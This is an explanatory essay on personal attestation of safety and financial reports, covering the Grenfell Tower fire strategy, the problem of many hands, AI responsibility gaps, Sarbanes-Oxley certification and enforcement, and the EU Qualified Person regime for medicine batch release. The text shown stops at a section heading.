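# Personal attestation of safety reports: executives, Qualified Persons, aviation delegates and AI developers

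## Personal attestation and the accountability gap in organisations

A personal attestation is a signed statement by a named person that an organisation's report, product or finding meets a stated standard. Laws that require one usually expose the signer to a personal penalty if the statement is false. Three duties of this kind are well established. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its annual and quarterly reports. In the European Union, a named expert called the Qualified Person must certify each batch of a medicine before it goes on sale. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegates some of its approvals to manufacturers, whose employees make the findings on its behalf. Legislators are now considering who, if anyone, should sign the safety reports of companies that develop advanced AI.

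An organisation can issue a false or empty safety report without any one person in it having decided to do so. Personal attestation duties respond to this old problem.

### The Grenfell Tower fire strategy

On 14 June 2017 a fire killed 72 people in Grenfell Tower, a recently reclad block of flats in west London. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), the fire spread so quickly mainly because the cladding panels had cores of polyethylene, a combustible plastic. The consultancy Exova had contracted to write the fire safety strategy for the refurbishment. English building regulations required the tower's outside walls to resist the spread of fire, and Exova addressed this requirement in one sentence, which gave the opinion that the changes would have "no adverse effect" on external fire spread and added that this "will be confirmed by an analysis in a future issue".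 Exova issued the strategy three times over about a year, the last time in November 2013, without changing that sentence, and nobody did the analysis.

The person at Exova who wrote the fire strategy had not read the architects' design reports, and he waited for details of the cladding that he never asked for. A colleague reviewed each version before it went out, but the reviewer of the second version did not know that the project included cladding and trusted him to deal with fire spread later. Artelia, the firm that administered the building contract for the client, recorded in its minutes that Exova had completed the strategy, although the Artelia employee who checked those minutes had noticed that work remained. The architects attached the third version to their application to the local authority's building control department, and the client and the main contractor, Rydon, wrote it into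 the building contract. Rydon then chose not to hire a fire consultant, partly, its staff said, because Exova had already produced a strategy. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that no fire engineer ever considered whether the cladding was safe.

More than nine years after the Grenfell fire, it is still undecided who should face trial for it. Reuters' *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026) reported on 30 September that police had submitted their full case files, with charging decisions due before June 2027. The files concern 20 companies and 54 individuals, according to Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people to prosecutors*. Lawyers who spoke to Law360 for *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* expect the cases to be hard to build because there are many possible defendants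 and the chains of responsibility between them are complex.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Two common responses are to blame whoever sits at the top of the hierarchy and to blame the whole body collectively. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. He proposed asking instead whether each person's own conduct was a cause of the outcome and whether the person acted freely and knowingly.

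Assigning responsibility then depends largely on sorting good excuses from bad ones. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejects the excuse that "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it worked for one employee it would work for the next, and in the end nobody would be responsible. He accepts ignorance as an excuse only where it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives can therefore be responsible for a subordinate's mistake that they did not foresee, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The Inquiry reasoned similarly about Exova. The strategy's author said that the architects had never sent him the cladding details. The Inquiry called this a poor excuse, since a competent fire engineer would have noticed the gap in the report and asked for the information he needed.

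Even so, Thompson concedes that this method has limits. After investigators have assigned blame to everyone who deserves it, the individual errors can still look small beside the harm. For example, a forgotten follow-up email and a careless line in meeting minutes do not seem to add up to 72 deaths.

Thompson grants that fining a company can compensate and deter without anyone having to settle whether a company is a moral agent, but he objects to punishing only the company. If the organisation alone is responsible, its members are either all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did. The company pays the fine, while the manager who pushed for an early finish may have collected the bonus and left. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the more easily the people who design, run and regulate a system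 can escape blame, the less reason they have to prevent harm. These are arguments rather than empirical findings, and a company that expects a large fine may well discipline its own staff, in which case the fine affects individuals indirectly.

There is also a case against naming individuals at all. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and one of its co-chairs later said that naming culprits would have split the commission and destroyed its credibility. Thompson understands the motive but thinks much was lost, because an account without individual responsibility is a poor guide for later officials.

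He would rather have organisations designate particular people in advance to monitor and correct their structure. If those people neglect the task, everyone then knows whom to hold responsible, however many people contributed to the disaster. A signing duty also picks out a person before anything has gone wrong, but that person usually vouches for one report or product rather than the design of the whole organisation.

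### What a signature adds

Attestation differs from authorship because a signer vouches for a report's content and may have written none of it. Every issue of the Grenfell strategy had an author, but he could still regard each one as a step towards a final version that he would write some day. He told the Inquiry that he had never considered the third issue to be final. If he had been required to sign a statement that the strategy dealt with external fire spread, he could not have regarded it as unfinished.

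An outside auditor examines work that other people prepared and controlled, usually by sampling it, and gives an opinion on whether it meets a standard. A signer in the sense used here is normally closer to the work and has some say over it. Outside checks are valuable, but insiders can rely on them too much. At Grenfell the outside check was building control, and a Rydon manager explained that the company did not normally engage fire consultants because it was building control's job to raise concerns. Independent advice does not guarantee a sound report either. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, the document that argues that a system is safe to operate, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent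 adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers.

Finally, company liability falls on the legal entity whether or not anyone signed. A signing duty usually leaves that liability in place and makes an individual accountable too.

The content of an attestation matters as much as who signs it. A signer can attest that a fact is true, for instance that a panel has a polyethylene core, and anyone can check by opening the panel. A signer can attest that a process took place, for instance that a second engineer reviewed a report, and the records will normally settle it. A signer can also attest that a judgement is sound, for instance that new cladding will not help a fire to spread, but only somebody with comparable skill and information can test that. Competent people may also disagree about a judgement, so a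 signer whose judgement turns out wrong did not necessarily attest falsely. The usual complaint is that the signer had no reasonable basis for the judgement or did not believe it.

A single signature often covers all of these claims, and the differences between them become clear only when something fails. At Grenfell, the statement "a colleague has reviewed this strategy" would have been true of every issued version, but the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found all three reviews defective because no reviewer noticed that the strategy failed to warn the designers about external fire spread. A cautious signer therefore has a motive to attest to the process rather than to their own judgement. "We followed the procedure" is the easiest of these claims to defend, and it gives residents the least information about their building's fire risk.

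### Answerability, liability and blame

People use "responsible" for several conditions that can occur separately. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), which discusses people who put AI agents to work, distinguishes answerability from blameworthiness. A person is answerable for a harm if she owes others an explanation and a justification of her conduct, and blameworthy if she is a fitting target of resentment or indignation. On this account, she can be answerable without being at fault, simply because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

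The signer of a safety report is fully answerable when she must explain a failure and can also face a personal consequence for it. Liability is the legal form of this exposure, in which a court or regulator can make her pay, bar her from her profession or send her to prison. Only some rules require proof of fault before she is liable.

Suppose a laboratory technician forges a test result so well that no reasonable check would reveal it, and an executive signs the report that relies on it. She has to explain how the false result got through, and she may be liable if the law is strict, but few people would say she is to blame. The technician is plainly to blame, yet he would not be liable under a law that applies only to people who sign. Someone with no power over the outcome can also be blamed, as a scapegoat.

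### Learning machines and the responsibility gap

Philosophers have argued since the early 2000s that some machines make the problem worse. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the premise that nobody can fairly be held responsible for something without knowing the relevant facts and having control over what happens. The operator of an ordinary machine answers for it while it works as specified, and the manufacturer answers when it does not. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules of behaviour, so neither of them can predict what it will do. In one of Matthias's examples, an adaptive lift strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and his firm loses a lot of money because he misses a meeting. The programmer wrote a suitable algorithm and the building's owner used it properly, so on Matthias's view no one is responsible. In a footnote about a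 program that diagnoses lung cancer, he considered having a human expert verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He dismissed this as a "trivial solution", because the program was meant for places without an expert, and if every machine could have its own expert nobody would need the machine.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts reactions to the gap into fatalism (nothing can close it), deflationism (existing institutions can absorb it) and a range of constructive proposals in between. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies were producing gaps in culpability before machine learning, which is relevant to signatures of every kind. In their account, machine learning adds opacity and unpredictability to Thompson's problem of many hands.

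### Closing a gap or relocating it

An accountability gap exists when there is a harm or a false report and nobody who could have prevented it has to answer for it. A signature closes the gap only if the signer had the power to stop the failure, had the access and skill to detect it, and faces a consequence that someone actually imposes. If any of these is missing, the signature identifies someone to blame but doesn't make the next failure less likely.

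The first two conditions are close to the qualities that Thompson wants in an overseer, independence and knowledge. Power has to include the freedom to use it, because a formal right to refuse gives little protection to an employee who would lose her job for refusing. Thompson also notes that independence and knowledge conflict, because the people who know an organisation best have usually spent years inside it and depend on it and on their friends there. A penalty that exists only in a statute does not satisfy the condition about consequences, which guards against a ritual Thompson describes, in which leaders announce that they "take responsibility" and then suffer nothing.

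It is hard to find anyone at Grenfell who met all of these conditions. The fire engineer who wrote the fire strategy had no experience of advising on cladding for high-rise flats, and his firm had no contract with Rydon once building began. The reviewer of the strategy's second issue had not seen the relevant drawings. Rydon's managers could have changed the panels or stopped the work, but they lacked the expertise to see why they should. A law requiring any one of them to sign would have identified someone for prosecutors to investigate. It might also have helped before the fire, because an engineer cannot honestly sign that a strategy is complete while it promises an analysis that nobody has started. He must either ask for the drawings or refuse to sign. But a refusal would have protected the residents only if Rydon could not go on building without his signature.

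## Vouching for a report: executive certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The executives who sign under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act have the power that the Grenfell fire engineer lacked. A chief executive can have a figure corrected, replace the person who produced it or hold back the filing. But she usually lacks first-hand knowledge, because a large company's quarterly report condenses a huge number of transactions that she never saw. Much of the certification duty makes sense as an attempt to address this lack of knowledge.

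### Why Congress acted in 2002

The Act followed a run of accounting frauds. The energy trader Enron used partnerships it controlled to keep debts and losses out of its accounts, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, told Congress in February 2002 that he had believed the company was in strong financial condition when he resigned the previous August. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments, which inflated its profits.

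Even before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the authorities could pursue an executive who lied. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, issued its certification rule, *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), it acknowledged that officers were already responsible for the company reports they signed and that general anti-fraud rules already covered material misstatements. But a fraud case depends on what the executive knew, and someone at the top of a large company can easily avoid knowing much. *SOX 302 Certifications*, by the lawyer Robert Zito, describes a 2006 case in which shareholders argued that Congress had passed the Act to remove this "head-in-the-sand" defence.

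The SEC required certification before Congress did. Its chairman, Harvey Pitt, said in May 2002 that it was considering a certification requirement, which President Bush had already included in a ten-point plan for corporate reform. On 27 June the SEC ordered 947 of the largest companies to certify their recent reports under oath. Congress then made the duty permanent and extended it to smaller companies through the Act, which became law on 30 July. The SEC's rule took effect on 29 August.

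### What the officers sign under section 302

Section 302 of the Act, now in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, directs the SEC to require a company's principal executive officer and principal financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. The SEC did so through Rule 13a-14 and a parallel rule, 15d-14, for companies that report under a different section of the securities laws. The requirement applies to banks, small companies and foreign companies that file these reports. It does not apply to the "current reports" that companies file between their regular reports to announce events such as mergers.

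Each officer begins by stating that he or she has reviewed the report. This statement describes what the officer did, and it is easy to make. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for signing officers, advises them to read and understand the entire filing and to be able to give a basis for each statement in it. The SEC estimated that this would add only five hours for a foreign company's annual report, and described the work as "reading and thinking critically" about the document.

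The officer then certifies, "based on my knowledge", that the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact whose absence would make the report misleading. A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Omissions matter because true statements can mislead, as when a company reports record sales but leaves out that its largest customer has just cancelled next year's orders.

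In the clause on fair presentation, the officer states, again based on personal knowledge, that the financial information fairly presents the company's financial condition, results and cash flows "in all material respects". The clause does not mention generally accepted accounting principles, the US rulebook for company accounts, and the SEC believed Congress intended a broader standard. In its view, fair presentation includes choosing suitable accounting policies, applying them properly and adding whatever else investors need for an accurate and complete picture. An officer therefore cannot defend a misleading report just by showing that it followed the rulebook. The officer has to make a judgement that outsiders will find hard to check.

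The longest clause covers two systems of controls. *Disclosure controls and procedures* carry information to the people who write and approve the report, including non-financial information such as a lawsuit or a failed product trial. *Internal control over financial reporting* is meant to give reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable, for instance by preventing one employee from both approving and paying an invoice. The officers state that they are responsible for both systems and designed them or supervised their design. They also state that they have evaluated the disclosure controls, and that the report gives their conclusions and discloses any recent change that materially affected internal control. The evaluation could originally date from any point in the 90 days before filing, but in 2003 the SEC required ordinary companies to evaluate the controls as of the end of the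 period the report covers.

The clause on controls does not include the words "based on my knowledge". If a subsidiary hides a loss and neither officer hears about it, both can truthfully say that they knew of no misstatement, but that is no longer a complete answer. They must still explain why the system they set up to inform them of such losses failed to do so, and whether they had evaluated it honestly. The hidden loss does not prove their certificate false, since they vouched for the system's design and their evaluation of it and did not promise that it would catch every problem.

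Finally, the officers certify that they have told the company's auditors and the board's audit committee about any significant weakness in internal control that is reasonably likely to harm the company's ability to report its finances. They also certify that they have disclosed any fraud, "whether or not material", by managers or by employees with a significant role in internal control. For example, if the accountant who closes a subsidiary's books has been padding his expenses by a few hundred dollars, officers who know about it have to report it. The sum is trivial for investors, but the company relies on the accountant's honesty for its figures.

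Officers may not change the wording of the certificate, even where a change looks inconsequential. They also may not have someone else sign under a power of attorney. *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports*, the text of Rule 15d-14 in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still included this prohibition in August 2026. Because the wording is fixed, an officer with doubts cannot write them into the certificate. She can have the report corrected, disclose the problem in the report, or refuse to sign and leave the company with a defective filing. This is stricter than the June 2002 order, which let an executive who could not certify explain why under oath.

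Under Section 304 of the Act, if misconduct leads to a material breach of the reporting rules and the company has to restate its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay the bonuses and share-sale profits they received in the 12 months after the faulty report came out. The section does not specify whose misconduct counts.

### The criminal certificate under section 906

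The same two officers also sign a shorter statement under section 906, which Congress placed among the federal crimes in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. This statement accompanies each periodic report that contains financial statements. In it, the officers certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the securities laws and that its information fairly presents the company's condition and results.

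The section 906 certification does not include the phrase "based on my knowledge", but an officer commits a crime only by certifying a report while knowing that it does not meet the requirements. The penalty is a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the officer also acts wilfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years, though the statute does not define the difference between knowing and wilful certification. An officer who is careless but believes the report meets the requirements commits no crime under either tier. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive tried under section 906, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

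The statute is headed "Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports", but its penalties apply only to people who certify falsely, not to officers who refuse to sign. The SEC dealt with refusal in its 2003 rule by treating a report without the section 906 certificate as incomplete, which puts the company in breach of its duty to file.

Companies *file* the section 302 certificate as part of the report but only *furnish* the section 906 certificate, which carries criminal penalties, alongside it. As a result, investors cannot use the section 906 certificate to sue under one of the provisions that cover misleading filings, and it does not automatically become part of the documents through which the company sells new shares. The SEC made the section 906 certificates public, although one commenter had asked it to keep them confidential for fear that plaintiffs would base lawsuits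 on them.

### From ledger to signature

The two officers depend on a chain of people below them. Suppose a maker of medical pumps has a dozen subsidiaries and a quarter that ends on 31 March. In the last week of March, a sales manager at one subsidiary persuades a distributor to take $3 million more stock than it needs, and promises over the telephone that the company will take back whatever the distributor cannot sell. A clerk enters the invoice, and the subsidiary's ledger shows $3 million of sales but no record of the promise. Because of that promise, the company may not yet have the right to count most of the money as revenue.

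In early April the subsidiary's accountants close the books and check them against bank and stock records. The subsidiary's finance director then signs a sub-certification, an internal statement that the company's top officers will rely on. In it she might state that the figures are complete, that she knows of no fraud or unrecorded agreements with customers, and that she has reported any controls that failed. Head office collects similar statements from the other subsidiaries, and perhaps from the company's chief lawyer about pending lawsuits and its head of sales about unusual contracts.

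The group's controller combines the ledgers and removes sales between subsidiaries, while other staff draft the commentary. Many companies then send the draft to a disclosure committee, which decides whether anything that has come up is important enough to tell investors. The SEC recommended such a committee in 2002 but did not require one. The outside auditor reviews the quarterly figures, a lighter check than the year-end audit. The chief executive and chief financial officer receive the draft and the sub-certifications with any exceptions, question the people who prepared them, and sign. All of this must happen within 40 or 45 days of the end of the quarter, depending on the company's size.

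Whether the $3 million goes undetected depends mostly on who has to sign and what they have to certify. If the subsidiary's finance director certifies that she knows of no side agreements, she is telling the truth. The controller can honestly rely on her, and the two officers can honestly rely on the controller, so all four can sign without knowing about the telephone call. The sales manager is the only employee who knows about it. If he also has to sign, and has to state whether he has promised any customer a right to return goods outside the written contract, he must either disclose the promise or lie in writing.

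Neither the Act nor the SEC's rules require sub-certifications, and the SEC has given no substantive guidance on them, as the lawyer Dave Lynn (2022) notes in *One More Anniversary*. Zito calls them a creation of "attorneys, accountants and consultants". A subordinate who signs a false sub-certification does not violate section 302, which applies only to the two top officers, though other laws against fraud apply to everyone. When Zito reviewed the cases in 2007, he found none in which the SEC had based a section 302 violation on an inaccurate sub-certification.

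Sub-certifications also protect senior executives. To convict an officer under section 906, prosecutors must prove that he knew the report was defective, and Lynn points out that this is harder when he has a file of signed statements to the contrary. More specific statements give him more protection. Lynn also warns that the practice can look like a way for the chief executive and chief financial officer to transfer responsibility to their subordinates. The same form can both protect executives and shift responsibility. Asking specific questions of people who know the answers helps prevent a false report, but a general assurance from someone who could not have known mainly helps the executive's legal defense.

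Lynn suggests questions for companies to ask themselves, including whether they have a plan for an employee who refuses to sign. A refusal may be the most useful result of the process, since it shows the chief financial officer where to look while there is still time to change the report. If a company treats refusal as disloyalty, employees will soon stop refusing.

The chain of certifications is weakest when the people at the top are committing the fraud. In 2007 the SEC accused senior executives of the hospital company Tenet Healthcare of exploiting a loophole in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, to meet earnings targets, without telling investors where the money came from. Each of them had signed sub-certifications. Tenet paid a $10 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations. Zito concludes that if the Act was supposed to prevent misreporting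 through certification, it "failed miserably in Tenet". That verdict is too harsh for this case, because Tenet's share price collapsed in the autumn of 2002, a few months after certification began. But he is right that collecting statements from the people running a scheme will not expose it.

US companies go through this cycle four times a year, for three quarterly reports and one annual report. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed to let companies replace the quarterly reports with a single semiannual one (Orrick, *SEC proposes elective semiannual reporting option for public companies*, 2026). Companies would choose each year by ticking a box on their annual report. The new semiannual form would keep the executive certifications, so officers of companies that chose it would sign twice a year instead of four times (FindKnowDo, *SEC Proposes to Allow Semiannual Reporting for Registered Issuers*).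 In the example above, neither officer would then have to vouch for a figure that included a false sale booked in March until the half-year report. The plan was still a proposal in late November, and four accounting scholars argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated its benefits and understated its harms.

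### How investors responded to the first certificates

The SEC's June 2002 order, which applied to companies with revenues above $1.2 billion, gave researchers an unusual chance to test the value of executive certification. Most of these companies had to certify by 14 August. Griffin and Lont (2003) count 695 companies with that deadline, of which 631 met it, although only 334 certificates fully satisfied the SEC's requirements by the end of the following day. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem studied 688 companies with the same deadline and put compliance higher, at more than 95 per cent. They report that every company that failed to certify was either in bankruptcy proceedings or already known to have accounting problems.

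Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem looked for a reaction in share prices. The usual method, an event study, estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market and then measures how far they depart from that pattern on the day of interest:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α and β are fitted to the share's behaviour before the event. If the market rises by 1 per cent, a share that normally matches the market (α = 0, β = 1) should also rise by 1 per cent. If the share instead rises by 3 per cent, its abnormal return is 2 per cent. The study found no significant abnormal returns for companies that certified or for those that did not, and no significant change in trading volume or volatility. Haslem told Yeager, in *FSU researcher*, that this was because the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". He concluded that certification imposed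 a cost without much benefit.

Griffin and Lont studied the same order and disagreed, arguing that nobody could predict whether certification was good or bad news for a given company, so averaging gains and losses could hide a real reaction. If half the shares rise by 2 per cent and half fall by 2 per cent, the average return is zero, although every price has moved. They therefore ignored the direction of each movement. They took the absolute difference between a share's return and the market's return, and divided it by the variation in that difference on ordinary days. By this measure, share prices moved more than usual around the SEC's order, the passage of the Act and each company's first certificate. The increase remained when they compared it with the same companies' filing dates in earlier years and allowed for earnings announcements.

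Griffin and Lont also had more specific objections to the rival study. It compared companies that certified on time with companies that mostly certified a little later, which is a weak contrast. It measured "normal" volatility over a period that included the days under test, and it did not account for companies that announced their earnings on those same days. These criticisms are reasonable and make the finding of no change in volatility less convincing. They cast less doubt on the finding that certification did not raise share prices on average, which Griffin and Lont did not set out to test.

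Griffin did not think investors had welcomed the certificates either. In a letter to the SEC, he attributed the extra volatility to uncertainty about what certification and the rest of the Act would cost. He found more volatility among smaller companies and warned that if it lasted, companies would have to pay more to raise money. The timing makes this reading uncertain. WorldCom made its admission two days before the SEC's order and went bankrupt four days before Congress passed the Act, so investors had other reasons to reconsider individual companies' accounts in those weeks. Comparing that period with calmer years cannot entirely remove the effect of those other reasons.

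Banks were an exception to the finding of no average gain. In *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, Hirtle (2005) studied 40 bank holding companies, all of which certified by the deadline. She estimates that certification raised their share prices by 0.85 to 1 per cent relative to the market. On the day of certification, only banks that signed at least five days early had significant gains. Hirtle suggests that the first few certificates settled most of the doubt about the others.

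She had expected banks to differ from other companies because outsiders find them hard to assess. A bank can change its holdings of liquid assets quickly, and its loans often depend on private information about the borrower. Within her sample, the gains were larger at banks with more of these features and at banks on which credit rating agencies disagreed. This makes it more likely that certification reassured investors. But 40 banks certified within the same two weeks, so it is hard to separate the effect of certification from anything else that moved bank shares at the time.

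The three results are compatible. Certification may have left the average large company's value unchanged, unsettled investors about individual companies, and reassured them about banks whose accounts they could not assess for themselves. On this view, investors learn something from a signature only when they have real doubts and no better way to resolve them.

None of the studies shows whether officers behaved differently. Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors saw the same prescribed words whether a chief financial officer had spent three weeks questioning the subsidiaries or had signed between meetings. The order also mostly covered reports that companies had already issued, so it could do little to improve how they prepared them. Haslem's verdict on costs and benefits goes further than his evidence, because the lack of a price reaction to one round of certificates does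 not show what the continuing duty is worth.

Evidence on later reporting would be more useful, and Hirtle offers a little. In the year after certification, analysts' forecasts of the banks' earnings varied significantly less, which could mean that the banks' accounts had become easier to interpret. She calls this finding preliminary. Any such improvement would be hard to attribute to the signatures, because the same Act created a new regulator for auditors and required managers to report each year on their internal controls. Section 302 also took effect at almost the same time for every company that filed periodic reports, so researchers can't compare these companies with similar US companies that didn't have to certify.

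### The enforcement record

*Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025), the fullest study of how often officers are penalised for false certificates, examines the SEC's use of Rule 13a-14 over more than two decades. The two legal scholars' summary on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog reports fewer than two dozen actions against chief executives and chief financial officers under the rule from 2020 to 2024, or under five a year. The SEC brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 and 583 in fiscal 2024, so certification cases made up less than 1 per cent of its enforcement actions.

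That percentage should be interpreted carefully, because the totals include many cases in which no certificate could have been at issue, such as insider trading by outsiders. They also include routine matters. Of the 456 actions in fiscal 2025, Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen (2026) count 84 against companies that filed late and 69 that followed automatically from other proceedings.

Steinberg and Steinberg read the SEC's Rule 13a-14 as covering careless certification as well as deliberate falsehood. Yet they found that the SEC had never brought a case under that rule alone alleging negligence, and had apparently brought only one alleging knowing misconduct. It has settled many certification claims based on negligence, but as part of wider cases. The officers it pursues mostly run small companies, and enforcement against officers of large US companies in the S&P 500 is "nearly nonexistent".

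Steinberg and Steinberg attribute the small number of cases to "a deliberate policy choice" by the SEC, rather than to officers making sure their reports are accurate because they fear the penalty. The pattern of charges favours their view. When the SEC accuses an officer of false certification, it nearly always accuses him of fraud as well, under a provision that dates from 1934. Zito noticed the same thing in 2007, in cases about executives who had backdated stock options, and described the certification charges as "piled on". Deterrence might explain why there are few false reports, but not why the SEC almost never relies on the certificate alone when it finds one.

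The certificate changes little for a dishonest executive, who could be charged with fraud without it. It could add most for an honest but careless executive who signs without asking enough questions, because the Steinbergs read Rule 13a-14 as applying to her even though fraud law does not.

Even when officers pay, the amounts can be modest. Posner describes a settlement over disclosure failures at Kiromic, a small biotechnology company, in which the former chief executive agreed to pay $125,000 and the former chief financial officer $20,000. The company paid no civil penalty because it had reported the problem and cooperated. Thompson had objected to the opposite outcome, in which the company pays and its managers face no penalty.

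The SEC's overall caseload has fallen since the period that Steinberg and Steinberg studied. The SEC brought 456 actions in fiscal 2025, the fewest in at least 20 years, and EconoTimes' *SEC Reports $1.095 Billion in Fiscal 2026 Ordered Relief* (2026) gives 348 for the following year. If certification cases have kept the same share of the total, the SEC now brings about three a year at most, among thousands of companies whose officers sign. If the chief executive of a large company honestly but carelessly certifies a false report, she risks her reputation and perhaps a bonus, but she has little reason to expect the SEC to pursue her over the certificate itself.

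## Power to withhold release: the EU Qualified Person

In the European Union, each batch of medicine (the output of one production run) must stay off the market until a Qualified Person (QP) certifies it. A QP can therefore block a batch by refusing to certify it, whereas a company whose chief financial officer refuses to sign has a defective filing but can go on trading.

A QP's certificate also covers much less than a quarterly report does. It applies to one batch, perhaps a few hundred thousand tablets made from the same ingredients on the same machines, and a laboratory can test samples of the batch before the QP decides whether to certify it.

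### Appointment, training and duties

European law created the role of Qualified Person (QP) in 1975, and the rules now stand in Articles 48 to 52 of *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the EU's general code on medicines for people. Under Article 48, every company with a manufacturing authorisation, the licence to make or import medicines, must have the services of at least one QP "permanently and continuously at his disposal". Because the requirement is for services, the QP can be a contractor instead of an employee. An owner with the qualifications can also act as his own QP.

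Article 49 requires a QP to have a university degree, normally at least four years long, in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. The course must cover listed core subjects, including organic chemistry, microbiology and toxicology. She then needs at least two years of practical experience at a licensed manufacturer, analysing active substances and testing finished medicines. A longer degree shortens this period. Article 50 let people who were already doing the job in the 1970s, or who had begun their degrees by then, continue or qualify on easier terms.

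Article 49 requires the Qualified Person to have qualifications that should enable them to understand the evidence. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has no similar requirement. It assigns certification by position in the company, so a chief executive must certify the balance sheet even if they cannot understand it.

Under Article 51, the Qualified Person must ensure that each batch made in the EU has been manufactured and checked in line with national law and the product's marketing authorisation. This is the licence for the medicine itself, and it specifies the ingredients, manufacturing process, sites, tests and acceptable limits for each test result. For a batch from outside the EU, she must also ensure that a laboratory in a member state has retested it. The laboratory must fully analyse what the medicine contains, measure at least every active substance, and carry out any other test the licence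 requires. The EU can waive this retesting where it has an agreement with the exporting country. She certifies each batch in a register, which inspectors can consult for at least five years.

*Directive 2001/83/EC* also requires the company to enable her to do her work, for instance by giving her the facilities she needs, and to tell the authorities immediately if it replaces her unexpectedly.

### What the 2026 reform changes

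The EU has just adopted a replacement for this directive. The European Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026, and Directive (EU) 2026/2649 appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December. It enters into force on 23 December, and most of its provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. Until then, the old articles should continue to govern QPs' work.

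The negotiators' final compromise text, in the Council of the European Union's *Directive on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (2026), leaves the Qualified Person's role almost intact. It renumbers the articles and makes a few changes of substance.

| Subject | Old article | Article in the February 2026 text | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a QP available | 48 | 151 | The QP must live and work in the EU |
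| Qualifications | 49 | 152 and Annex III | The company and the QP must ensure that her experience suits the products she certifies |
| Duties | 51 | 153 | The QP gains duties over decentralised sites |
| Discipline | 52 | 154 | A suspension covers all the manufacturing authorisations concerned |

According to the trade article *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, the conditions in the new annex bring no "real relief" to companies that find it hard to recruit QPs.

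Decentralised manufacturing is the largest addition. Some treatments have to be finished close to the patient, so a central site will be able to run several smaller local ones. The central site's QP must supervise the local sites, audit them regularly and visit in person from time to time. The Council of the European Union text also requires the company to give her resources in proportion to the number of local sites. If anything affects the quality or safety of their products, she and the marketing authorisation holder must each inform the authorities "without undue delay", so she cannot meet her duty by telling only her manager.

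### One batch from factory to warehouse

The articles leave the daily routine to guidance. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), divides batch release into three stages: checking, certification and transfer to saleable stock.

Suppose a company sells a blood-pressure tablet. A factory in China makes the active substance, a factory in Italy mixes it with the other ingredients and presses the tablets, and a plant in Belgium packs them. The marketing authorisation names the Belgian plant as the site that certifies each batch.

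In Italy, the operators record each weight, mixing time and temperature as they work. The laboratory tests samples for identity, strength, impurities and how fast the tablets dissolve, and compares the results with the limits in the marketing authorisation. An Italian QP reviews the records and test results and signs a *confirmation*, a statement that her site did its part correctly. The tablets travel under quarantine to Belgium, where staff pack them and add the safety features that help pharmacists recognise a fake.

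The Belgian QP now has to decide whether to certify the batch. She has the Italian confirmation, the test results, a diagram of the whole supply chain back to the Chinese factory, the reports of audits at each site, and a record of anything that went wrong. If she is satisfied, she signs a certificate and enters the batch in the register. The certificate identifies the product, the batch and the destination countries, and states that all the manufacturing stages took place "in full compliance with the GMP requirements of the EU" and with the marketing authorisation.

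The warehouse may transfer the batch of tablets to saleable stock only after the plant sends the warehouse a formal notice of certification. Until then, the European Commission expects the company to have safeguards against releasing the batch by mistake, such as a locked area with separate labels or a computer system that blocks the shipment.

If the finished tablets come from, say, India, a second round of testing gives the QP evidence that the foreign factory did not produce. However, the company may take the samples at the Indian factory before shipping, and a factory that wanted to hide a defect could choose good ones. The European Commission therefore asks for an audit of the sampling, a study comparing samples from before and after import, and random tests of samples taken after arrival. Executives who certify accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act have an outside auditor, but nobody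 rechecks every transaction before they sign.

### Three personal duties and 21 that others may perform

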